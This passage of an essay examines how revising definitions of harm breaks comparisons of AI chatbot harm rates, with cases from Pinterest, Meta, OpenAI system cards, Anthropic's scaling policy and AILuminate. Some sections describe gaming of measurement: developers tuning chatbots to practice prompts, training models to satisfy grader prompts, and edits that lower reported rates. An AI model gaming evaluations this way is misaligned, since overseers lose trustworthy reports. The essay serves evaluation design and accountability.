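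Changes in norms and laws can also justify revising a definition. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The law gave any platform whose definition covered only real photographs a good reason to widen it, whatever its own experts thought.

Persistent disagreement among labellers is weaker evidence that a definition needs revising, because bad training can cause it as well as bad wording. At Pinterest, a low Cohen's kappa triggers a review, and Tian and colleagues list an ambiguous policy and ineffective training as possible causes. Retraining takes less work than rewriting, so a team should try it first and revise the text only if labellers still disagree on the same items.

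An unwelcome rate is never by itself a reason to revise a definition, since a team that keeps rewriting will eventually find a wording that gives a better number. Sometimes the problem is in the test. When OpenAI investigated one of GPT-5.5's safety scores, it found that the score came from requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, so the test needed fixing, not the policy.

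### A frozen definition or a moving one

The International Classification of Diseases is the list of diagnoses that the World Health Organization maintains for health statistics. Its ninth revision, from the 1970s, listed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and the tenth removed it. A health service that kept using the ninth revision so that its figures stayed comparable from year to year would have continued to count gay patients as mentally ill. More careful labelling could not have fixed this error, because it was in the definition itself.

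A definition that changes freely has the opposite fault. Suppose the invented chatbot gets worse, and harmful conversations, as the old definition counts them, rise from 1,000 to 1,250 a month. In the same month, a revision exempts a fifth of them. The organisation reports 1,000 both times. Each figure is correct under the definition then in use, but anyone reading the monthly chart will conclude that nothing happened. Small revisions can gradually hide an increase too, particularly if an organisation finds it easier to agree on exemptions than on new prohibitions.

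The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. The organisation needs its current understanding of the harm to decide which replies to fix. To find out whether the chatbot has got worse since last year, it needs to apply the same definition to both years, even if that definition is outdated. It can therefore make the new text its main definition and keep measuring with the old one as a second series.

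A team can't keep measuring with both the old and new definitions forever, because each needs its own expert labels and its own tested grader. Experts also find it hard to apply a definition they no longer believe in, so the old series of results will probably become less trustworthy over time. It is usually better to use both definitions for a limited period and then publish a conversion between them.

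### Labelling the same items under both versions

Pinterest ties every label to a specific version of its policy that nobody can alter afterwards. When the policy changes, its specialists take the central step of relabeling the existing gold set under the new text, so every item has an old label and a new one. Tian and colleagues, who document the process, call the items whose labels differ the "policy delta". Pinterest shows product and policy staff a diagram of the flows from each old label to each new one before anyone changes a grader. Staff can then notice, for example, that a sentence meant to exempt a few odd cases has exempted a whole category, while it is still easy to change. The paper is evidence that the method works in practice, but it gives no figures for any actual revision, so it doesn't show how large such changes tend to be.

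Suppose the invented chatbot's experts have a gold set with 100 replies that are harmful under the old text and 900 borderline replies that are not. Their revision adds rules against praising scars or extreme fasting. It also exempts replies that acknowledge the relief a user got from self-harm but go on to recommend treatment. Under the new text, 20 of the 100 harmful replies are no longer harmful, and 45 of the 900 others become harmful. The policy delta is therefore 65 replies.

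The old labels may be a year old, and the experts' standards may have shifted since then. If so, some of the 65 changes were not caused by the revision. The team can check by having experts blindly re-label 200 randomly chosen items under the old text. If ten of those labels change, much of the apparent delta may come from the experts' changed standards. This check adds a fifth to the labelling work, and Tian and colleagues don't include it in their account of the method.

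Pinterest then retests all its graders, both people and language models, against the new labels only. Tian and colleagues argue that this is enough to detect regressions, because a grader that has got worse at rules that still apply will have a lower overall score. But a gain on the changed items can hide a loss on the rest. In the invented gold set, testing against the new labels might give these results.

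| Replies on which the grader matches the new labels | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 935 replies whose label stayed the same | 860 | 830 |
| 65 replies whose label changed | 10 | 55 |
| All 1,000 | 870 | 885 |

The overall score rises by 1.5 points, but the new prompt makes 30 more errors on the replies whose labels did not change. Those replies represent nearly all of the chatbot's traffic, so the team should improve the prompt before adopting it. Splitting the results this way takes no extra work because the team already knows which labels changed.

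### From the gold set to a conversion factor

Harmful replies in this gold set have gone from 100 to 125, an increase of 25%. It would be natural, and wrong, to expect the live rate to rise by 25% too. Suppose replies that are harmful under the old text make up 0.1% of traffic, and borderline replies like the 900 make up 0.5%. Four-fifths of the first group stay harmful and one-twentieth of the second group becomes harmful:

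new rate = 0.1% × 80/100 + 0.5% × 45/900 = 0.08% + 0.025% = 0.105%

The real rate rises by 5%, so the conversion factor is 1.05. The gold set exaggerates the increase because it has nine borderline replies for every harmful one, while traffic has only five. If traffic had four, the revision would leave the rate unchanged, and if it had three, the rate would fall to 0.095%. A gold set can show which replies a revision affects, but only a sample of traffic can show how common those replies are, which is needed to calculate the new rate.

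The factor is also uncertain. The new rate, estimated from 100 and 900 replies, has a 95% margin of about ±0.011 percentage points, so it could be anywhere from 0.094% to 0.116%. The team can't yet tell whether its revision raised or lowered the rate. Halving the margin would take about four times as many double-labelled replies.

The calculation also assumes that the revision doesn't change how the other 99.4% of traffic is classified. If the new fasting rule counted one in 10,000 of these ordinary conversations as harmful, perhaps ones where people ask the chatbot about diets, the rate would be 0.115%. To rule that out, experts would have to read about 30,000 ordinary conversations and find none that the rule covers. It is quicker to run the grader with the new prompt on ordinary traffic and have experts read what it newly flags, but this misses any cases the grader can't recognise.

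Once whoever is responsible has approved the new text, both versions should run on the same live traffic for a while. Comparing the two graders' rates isn't enough to find the conversion factor, because the new prompt may make different mistakes. Suppose it still catches 90% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags 0.12% of harmless ones instead of 0.10%. The measured rate could then rise by 13%, from 0.19% to 0.214%, even though the new definition raises the true rate by only 5%. The team therefore has to correct each version's rate with expert labels made under that version.

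A three-month overlap would show whether the factor is steady, which it may not be. If borderline replies doubled to 1% of traffic while the old rate stayed at 0.1%, the new rate would be 0.13% and the factor 1.3. A factor measured in one spring is weak evidence about a chatbot with different users two years later. Chaining several factors, one for each revision, makes this worse because each factor adds its own error.

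An organisation that has stored a random sample of its old conversations can avoid some of this by grading them again under the new definition and extending the new series backwards. If it stored only the conversations that the old grader flagged, it would have the replies that no longer count as harmful but few of those that count only under the new definition. Earlier months would then look safer than they were, and the chatbot would seem to have got worse on the day of the revision.

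The published chart should mark the break with a gap or a vertical line and show the version number on each side. For the months of overlap, it should give both rates alongside the conversion factor and its margin of error. Multiplying the old figures by 1.05 and joining the two series into one smooth line would hide the most uncertain step in the calculation.

### Death certificates coded twice

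Official statisticians have long handled breaks this way. The United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD for deaths from 1999 onwards. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency that compiles death records, took more than 1.8 million deaths from 1996 and coded their causes under both revisions. In 2001 it published a comparability ratio for each cause:

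comparability ratio = deaths assigned to a cause under ICD-10 ÷ deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

The ratio was 0.698 for influenza and pneumonia, 1.554 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.996 for suicide. Under the tenth revision's rules, fatal pneumonia is more often classified as a consequence of another illness on the certificate, and some deaths that the ninth revision recorded under a form of dementia count as Alzheimer's.

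Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from about 92,000 in 1998 to about 64,000 in 1999, a drop of 31%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.698, the ratio from the double coding, gives about 64,000, so practically the entire drop came from the new coding rules. Without the double coding, the drop could have been mistaken for a real decline in deaths and credited to a vaccine.

These ratios could convert national totals directly because the sample was most of a year's actual deaths rather than a collection of difficult certificates. To get an equally good conversion factor, a harm team needs to double-label a sample of its real traffic or weight its gold set as described above. The ratios also varied widely between causes of death, which is a reason not to use a single factor for all "harmful content". One revision barely changed the count of suicides but raised the count of Alzheimer's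 deaths by more than half, and a chatbot's harm categories could easily differ as much.

A ratio close to 1 doesn't prove that little has changed, either. If 20 of the invented chatbot's 100 harmful replies had left the count and 20 others had joined it, the ratio would be exactly 1, but a fifth of the counted replies would be of a different kind. Pinterest's flow diagram would show these changes.

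### Meta's hateful conduct policy

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The new policy permits some speech that the old one banned, including claims that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta also announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, and it would generally wait for users to report less serious ones.

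Meta's prevalence estimates, like Pinterest's, are shares of views. In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Meta said prevalence was largely unchanged in most areas, while mistaken enforcement in the United States had fallen by about half. For hateful conduct, stable prevalence isn't evidence that the looser policy did no harm, because a post that the rules now permit no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it.

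Narrower rules lower the measured rate, while less active enforcement raises it because violating posts stay up longer. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.020% of views went to posts that broke the old policy, and that the rewrite permitted a quarter of them. The rate under the new text would drop to 0.015%. If Meta then reported 0.020% again, the share of views going to posts that are still banned would have risen by a third, and that figure would exclude views of the newly permitted posts. An unchanged rate would fit a small rewrite and steady enforcement equally well.

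The reports since then can show whether people are seeing more or less of what Meta now bans, as long as the text and the way reviewers apply it stay the same, but not whether people see more of what Meta banned in 2024. To measure that, Meta would have needed reviewers to label one random sample of views from late 2024 and another from 2025 under both the old and new texts. This would have been a modest addition, since prevalence sampling already supplies the posts, but the report included no such comparison.

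The number of posts Meta removes is even harder to interpret. It can fall because fewer posts break the rules, because the rules cover less, or because Meta looks for violations less actively. In early 2025, at least the last two were happening at once.

### OpenAI's mental-health benchmarks

OpenAI's scores raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. The company publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. In October 2025 it added benchmarks for mental health and emotional reliance, based on definitions it had reviewed with outside clinicians. It warned that they might change, and they soon did. The table compares scores across cards for models that appear in more than one. Each score is the share of replies that a grader did not find in breach of policy.

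| Model | Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Emotional reliance | 0.507 (October 2025) | 0.688 (November 2025) |
| GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Mental health | 0.273 (October 2025) | 0.251 (November 2025) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.911 (March 2026) | 0.924 (May), 0.816 (August) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.913 (May 2026) | 0.839 (August) |

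The score rose from 0.507 to 0.688 in 16 days, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) doesn't explain why. Both cards name the August 15 version of the model, so the test or its grader had probably changed. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the test had roughly the 1,000 conversations that OpenAI mentioned when announcing the October update, since two runs of that size would seldom differ by more than about four points.

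The change affected comparisons within a card much less. In the October card, the share of failing replies on emotional reliance fell from 49.3% for the August model to 2.4% for the October model. In the November card, it fell from 31.2% to 1.4%. Both are reductions of about 95%. But comparing the August model's score from the October card with GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.945 from the November card gives a gain of 44 points, while the November card alone shows a gain of 26.

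A larger break came in March 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. The earlier tests used fixed conversations and scored only the model's final reply. The new ones score every reply and report the share that comply. This makes a score of 0.9 ambiguous in a way that matters for users at risk. If conversations have ten replies each, it could mean that one conversation in ten is bad throughout, or that every conversation contains one bad reply. OpenAI also ran the new tests on two older models, which gave readers a baseline. For self-harm it kept the older kind of test as well, on which GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.895, but it published no such scores for mental health or emotional reliance.

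Scores on the new self-harm test then changed too. Between May and August, GPT-5.3 Instant's failure rate rose from 7.6% to 18.4%, and GPT-5.5 Instant's from 8.7% to 16.1%. The first rate multiplied by 2.4 and the second by less than 1.9, so no single factor converts May's scores into August's. GPT-5.3 Instant had the lower failure rate in May but the higher one in August. Some of this may be noise, but GPT-5.3 Instant's 11-point rise is larger than the slight variation that OpenAI says can occur because comparison scores come from the latest versions of older models. OpenAI announced its revised policies on suicide and self-harm ten days after the May card, and these models' scores on mental health and emotional reliance barely changed. Both facts are consistent with a stricter self-harm standard, but OpenAI has not confirmed that this was the cause.

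The August card introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.901. Whether that looks like progress depends on the baseline. It seems slightly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant's March score of 0.911. In the August card, however, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.816, so GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly better than that model, though worse than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 0.967. Only the August comparisons are between models that took the same test.

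OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones because policies, graders and datasets change over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning. It also renames the main measure "safe completion rate" and describes it as covering the model's actions as well as its responses. OpenAI therefore kept its mental-health benchmarks comparable within each card, by retesting older models, but not from one card to the next.

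Testing older models again is the most valuable part of the procedure, and many organisations skip it. The cards don't give a version number for each test or list what changed, so outsiders can't tell whether results changed because of a stricter policy, a harsher grader or harder conversations. OpenAI has documented changes better elsewhere. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the company had merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories, and had renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the category itself. For GPT-6 Astra, a dated change log records that OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests and that an appendix now gives the model's results on the updated versions. Readers can compare the same model's results before and after the change, a comparison that was also needed for the self-harm benchmark in August.

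Live experiments give some protection against changes in the definition of harm. OpenAI shows different models to different users at the same time, so revising the definition affects both groups equally. In August these experiments found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, although GPT-5.6 Sol had done significantly worse than the June model on the benchmark. But such replies are extremely rare and the experiments are small, and OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the resulting estimates have wide error bars. The experiments also compare only models that are running now, so they can't restore a trend broken by a revision.

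### Relabelling decided cases

Part of the work of revising a definition is getting the grader to apply the new version. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose changing a library of decided cases rather than the grader's models. They built their system, CaseLaw, at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote.

The library holds 40,000 posts that moderators have labelled. When a new post arrives, a model called NoteCap condenses its text, images, video and speech into a few quoted fragments, a summary of the main claim, and a note of its topic and manner of expression. A second model converts this into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts with similar meanings. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in the library, discards any that aren't similar enough, and applies the most common label among the rest. If none are similar enough, it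 sends the new post to a person. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the posts it affects, and nobody has to retrain a model or edit a prompt.

The test used 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels from safe to high risk. A simulated revision then added four exemptions, such as one for posts that discuss one individual factually without generalising to everyone of that sex. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table shows precision and recall averaged over the four levels.

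| Method | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier that also consults similar cases | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Model trained on the labelled posts | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |

CaseLaw's performance hardly dropped, which is good evidence that relabelling cases can carry out a revision. The comparison with training is weaker evidence because the trained model wasn't retrained on the revised labels, which might have closed much of the gap. A model that still followed the old labels would get most of the changed fifth wrong, and its recall would drop from 77% to a little over 61%. The trained model's recall dropped to 66%, about what one would expect if it had learned very little about the exemptions. CaseLaw has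 the advantage of not needing retraining, but the comparison doesn't show that it would beat a retrained model. The prompted model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is openly available and fairly small, so its scores are weak evidence of what the leading models could do with the same policy.

The exemptions also only moved posts to lower risk levels, and no rule reclassified a safe post as harmful. Lifting a ban may be easier for this method than adding one, because the relevant cases are already in the library with fragments that somebody once found suspicious. NoteCap picks out fragments that seem relevant to potential risk. If it learned to do this before anyone worried about praise for fasting, it might leave that praise out of its summary, and relabelling cases would not help. Lu and colleagues assume that the meaning of content stays fairly stable while policies change, which is more plausible when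 a boundary moves than when a new harm is added.

The method saves computation more than expert labour. If the library changed in the same proportion as the full set of posts, a revision like this one would require about 8,000 new labels, and somebody would first have to find the affected cases. A smaller library would need fewer new labels but performs worse. Average F1 was 64% with 1,000 cases, compared with 83.8% with 40,000. Imbalance between labels also reduces performance. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3%, and the lowest recall for any label was 51.4%. A revision that downgrades thousands of cases at once can cause this kind of imbalance.

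CaseLaw could make old and new results easier to compare because each case could carry two labels, one for each version of the policy, though Lu and colleagues don't test this. The system would retrieve the same 16 cases for a post and count their votes once with each set of labels, so any difference between the two results would come from the labels. In repeated runs, the five closest cases never changed with NoteCap, but they changed for about 8% to 12% of posts when GPT-6.1 Sol replaced it. A team could therefore run an old and a new series side by side with almost no extra computation, provided it didn't change each case's similarity threshold.

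CaseLaw would still make too many errors for an uncorrected count of a rare harm to be reliable. Under the revised policy, it recognised 88% of safe posts as safe and assigned some level of risk to the other 12%. If one post in 1,000 is harmful, false alarms at that rate would outnumber real cases by more than 100 to one under either version of the policy. A conversion factor calculated from those raw counts would mostly reflect how the revision changed the number of false alarms.

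## Who may change a definition, and what must be recorded

A company that measures harm in its own chatbot usually writes the definition of harm, hires the experts who apply it, and sets the threshold for a defect. It can change all three, and it looks better when the defect rate is low. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest, because a team choosing between two defensible wordings may find the one that produces a lower rate more convincing.

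Suppose the invented chatbot has 1,000 harmful conversations in a million and a grader that always matches the experts. The organisation exempts replies that end with a helpline number, which removes 200 conversations from the count. It replaces one of its three clinicians with a more lenient colleague, so the majority no longer rates 150 borderline conversations as harmful. Then it raises the defect threshold so that severity 4 passes, which removes another 300. If each edit affects different conversations, the reported rate falls from 0.1% to 0.035%, even though the chatbot's replies have not changed.

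Any of these edits could be justified. A helpline number may make a reply safer, and clinicians change jobs. A change of clinician would be the hardest for outsiders to notice, because the text and the threshold stay the same.

Relabelling a gold set before adopting a revision, as Pinterest does, lets staff catch a badly worded exemption, but it also lets them see which wording gives the lowest rate. An organisation could show the people who approve a revision only the items whose labels change, and calculate the new rate after they have settled the text. It also helps if the approvers are not accountable for the rate.

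### A developer's own policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons. Its thresholds serve a similar purpose to a harm definition because they determine which models call for stronger safeguards, though the policy doesn't define a harm rate. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog.

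The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. For most of the smaller revisions, Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with every insertion and deletion marked. It lists none for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, which it explains in a separate post. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but this was also the revision that critics objected to most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

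One threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The wording in version 3.0 could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and version 3.1 specified the first meaning. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress at its old pace when progress would otherwise have slowed to half that. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but such a trend might continue steadily rather than accelerate. Anthropic added that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

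That version took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the models covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report lists the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons as updated since the previous report, from February. The two reports' findings on these risks were therefore made under different wordings, which affects any comparison between them.

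Informed readers still disagree about how to apply the new wording. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted evidence.

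Harm teams have a remedy for this kind of disagreement that would also work for thresholds. Before adopting a wording, a company could write 20 imaginary cases, including the one that version 3.4 settled, and ask several outsiders to judge independently which ones cross the threshold. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. Applying the old and new wordings to the same cases would also show how much a revision changes. At present, readers mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own description of its revisions. In its changelog, Anthropic describes the version 3.1 edits as mostly clarifications but acknowledges "some substantive changes".

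The wording also affects oversight, because the policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research. A narrower threshold therefore delays a compulsory check on Anthropic, which wrote the threshold. There is no sign that Anthropic narrowed it for that reason, and METR reviewed the August report anyway. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review whether or not a model has crossed the threshold, though the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

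Zvi expects any leading AI company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a way around it. He would still allow lenient revisions, because a company that can never relax a rule has a reason not to write a strict one. But he wants much stronger grounds for a revision when a decision already depends on it. A harm team could adopt a simple version of this by judging a model already in testing for release under the old definition and applying any revision from the next model onwards.

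Anthropic loosened one of its rules after breaking it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. A company that only wanted an easier deadline might have given the same reason, but readers can judge for themselves because Anthropic published the lapse, the old rule and the explanation.

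### A shared benchmark

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry-standard AI tests. Its working group includes AI companies, academics and civil society groups. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, including suicide and self-harm. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the benchmark's parts: a set of imaginary users who might write hazardous prompts, a taxonomy of those prompts, and guidelines for deciding whether a reply is "violating" or "non-violating". Specialised grader models apply the guidelines.

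This arrangement reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. The companies whose products are tested also help write the test, and they might all prefer a lenient definition. But a company that proposed an exemption for its own chatbot's behavior would have to persuade competitors who gain nothing from it, which it does not have to do when it edits its own policy.

Even under a shared standard, results from different versions of a benchmark may not be comparable. In the April 2024 trial version of the MLCommons benchmark, a single model, Meta's Llama Guard, graded the replies. MLCommons now uses a tuned ensemble, which combines the verdicts of several grader models, so a system's result could change between the two versions because of the grader alone.

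The trial version also rated systems relative to other models, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). The comparison group was the best of the tested publicly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and only the lowest-risk rating had an absolute standard. Suppose a chatbot and the comparison group both violate the guidelines in 2% of replies. If the group improves to 1% a year later, the chatbot will get a worse rating even if its replies haven't changed. A relative rating suits a buyer choosing a product this year, but someone who wants to know whether a product has become safer needs the underlying percentage.

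The invented chatbot's owner could use AILuminate to compare the chatbot with rivals on self-harm, but not to estimate how many harmful conversations it has each month, because AILuminate uses prompts written for the test rather than a sample of what users ask.

### Official guidance

NIST, the American standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models. It invited comments on the first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026. Groups with quite different concerns responded, including civil rights organisations, which wrote jointly in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), and researchers at Princeton University, whose *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on their work on how reliably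 AI agents behave. Public comment lets outsiders object before a text is final, an opportunity that company boards and industry working groups are not required to give.

A companion document from NIST analyses the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks, using a method that in many cases estimates statistical uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But those benchmarks are exam-style tests with right answers. A precise margin of error for a harm rate is of little use if the experts who produced the labels were applying different definitions.

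The international best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that test AI, covers how to run automated evaluations. It excludes how evaluators should build their own evaluations and how to interpret the results, so a team could follow it faithfully and still have a vague definition of harm.

Some laws require part of the record. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a justification within 30 days if they materially change their framework for catastrophic risks. Neither law requires an organisation to publish the labelling guideline used to measure a harm rate. A platform's error rate is hard to interpret without the guideline that determined what counted as an error.

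| | Anthropic's policy | AILuminate | NIST's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it defines | When a model crosses a threshold for catastrophic risk | Which replies violate the standard | How to run and report a benchmark test |
| Who drafts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Working group of companies, academics and civil society | A centre within NIST |
| Who approves | Board, after consulting the Trust | The working group, which aims for consensus | NIST, after public comment |
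| Revisions | Five versions from February to July 2026 | April 2024, December 2024, February 2025 | First public draft in early 2026 |
| What the public sees | Full text, changelog and most redlines | Standard, practice prompts and grades | Draft text |

A company's own policy is the easiest of the three to revise, so the company can respond quickly to a new harm but can also change the policy for convenience. An organisation could keep that speed and add some of the restraint of the other two by letting its experts draft revisions to a harm definition whenever they need to and having someone outside the product team approve them on fixed dates.

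### The minimum record for a published rate

Readers can't judge whether a rate fell for a good reason unless the organisation publishes what it measured and how. The table lists the minimum to publish and compares it with a recent figure, OpenAI's self-harm score of 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026.

| What to publish | What readers have for the August score |
|---|---|
| The definition, with a version number and date | No version number, although OpenAI announced revised self-harm policies between its May and August cards |
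| The guideline and the defect definition | A reply fails if the grader finds that it breaches policy |
| Who the experts were, and how far they agreed | Clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time in October 2025, before the revision |
| The grader's model version, prompt and settings | Too little to tell whether the grader changed after May |
| The grader's recall and false positive rate, with dates | The score is the grader's own count, with no correction for its mistakes |
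| Breaks in the series, with results on both sides | A general warning about comparing cards, and new scores for older models |

OpenAI does best on the last line, because it retested older models. But nobody outside the company can use the score to estimate how many replies actually breached the policy. The grader failed 9.9% of replies, and very different breach rates could produce that score, as two invented pairs of error rates show. If the grader caught 90% of real breaches and wrongly failed 5% of acceptable replies, about 6% of the replies in the test would be real breaches. If it caught 80% and wrongly failed 1%, about 11% would be.

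The record should also show which conversations never reached the grader. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and was disclosed in Anthropic's August report. Those filters block content, but a grader that counts it can miss conversations in the same way. If a fifth of the invented chatbot's conversations bypassed the grader but were still counted in the total, the organisation's reported rate would fall by about a fifth.

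Finally, each revision needs a line recording who proposed it, who approved it, why, and how it changed the rate. METR (2026) set a good example in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It published both its original and its updated review, with an appendix on the differences.

Organisations have some good reasons to withhold parts of this record. A published grader prompt could help spammers evade a platform's filters, and a developer could train its chatbot to satisfy the prompt instead of avoiding the harm. An organisation can give the confidential parts to an auditor and publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the prompt behind March's rate is the one the organisation had in March. Withholding error rates is harder to justify, since they reveal much less than the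 prompt does about how to evade a grader.

### Other languages and cultures

An expert panel's agreement applies only to the languages and cultures it knows. The invented chatbot's definition now counts praise for extreme fasting as harmful. Suppose a user writes in Malay during Ramadan that she has fasted all day despite feeling weak, and the chatbot congratulates her. An English-speaking clinician might call this encouragement of self-harm, while a Malaysian colleague might see ordinary religious observance, or might know which details would make it worrying. The English definition doesn't settle the case. Translating it is also a form of revision, because the translator's words for "extreme" and "encourages" may cover more or less than the originals. Each translation should therefore have its own version number and test of expert agreement.

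A joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute compared automated graders with people in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. Participants from countries including Japan, Kenya, France and South Korea tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Language models and people both judged the replies. Agreement between them varied, as did the strength of the tested models' safeguards. The participants called for translations that fit the local culture, tougher testing of grader prompts and clearer guidelines for human labellers, whose instructions can also cause disagreement with a grader. The results are a reason to test graders in each language, but the exercise covered only two models and did not include self-harm, so it does not provide error rates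 to reuse.

If a grader's error rates differ between groups of users, a chatbot can look safer for one group than another when it isn't. Suppose the chatbot encourages self-harm in 0.1% of conversations in both English and Malay, and the grader catches 90% of these in both languages. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations in English and 0.5% in Malay, it will report rates of 0.19% for English and 0.59% for Malay. If it instead wrongly flags 0.1% in both languages but catches only 40% of harmful Malay conversations, it will report 0.14% for Malay, and the chatbot will seem safer in Malay than in English.

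A single worldwide rate would hide both problems. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, and a harm team could do the same. Auditing 400 flagged conversations takes about 13 hours, so ten languages would need about 130 hours from clinicians who speak them, not counting any work on recall. A team that can't do this should publish rates only for the languages it has checked and list the others as unmeasured. AILuminate has expanded gradually, adding French in February 2025 with the AI Verify Foundation, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons lists Chinese and Hindi as in development.

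Someone still has to decide between the two clinicians in the Ramadan case. One worldwide ruling makes rates comparable but imposes one culture's view on everyone. Separate rulings fit local norms better, but a difference between two countries' rates may then come from the rulings rather than the chatbot's behaviour. The team can handle this as it would any other revision, by labelling a shared set of items under both rulings and publishing the difference.

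### Outside control of the gold set

Whoever holds the gold set can decide whether a grader passes, so some people want outside evaluators to hold it. A developer that can't see the items can't drop the ones its grader gets wrong, relabel them, or keep rewriting the grader's prompt until it fits them. AILuminate works partly this way, since developers had no advance knowledge of the test prompts and no access to the model that graded the replies, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Defense One (2026) reports that NIST began a voluntary programme in July 2026 in which it supplies blind test data, metrics and scoring. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet measure harmful replies.

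Keeping test prompts secret makes it harder for an honest developer to learn from its failures. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes a compromise of 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones. The split can also reveal overfitting. Suppose a chatbot fails 2% of 1,000 practice prompts about self-harm and 5% of 1,000 private ones. If the two sets are equally hard, the gap is too large to be chance, and the developer has probably tuned the chatbot to the practice set. Private prompts don't stay secret forever, because the evaluator has to send them to the chatbot, and a developer that hosts its own chatbot can log them.

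Privacy is a more serious obstacle. A gold set must be drawn from live traffic to give accurate error rates for that traffic, and people who tell a chatbot about self-harm have not agreed to let a testing company read their messages. An outside evaluator can avoid this problem by using invented conversations, but its error rates may not apply to real ones. Outside control can also spread mistakes, because if a single evaluator's clinicians all overlook the same harm, that harm will be missing from the measured rate of every chatbot it tests.

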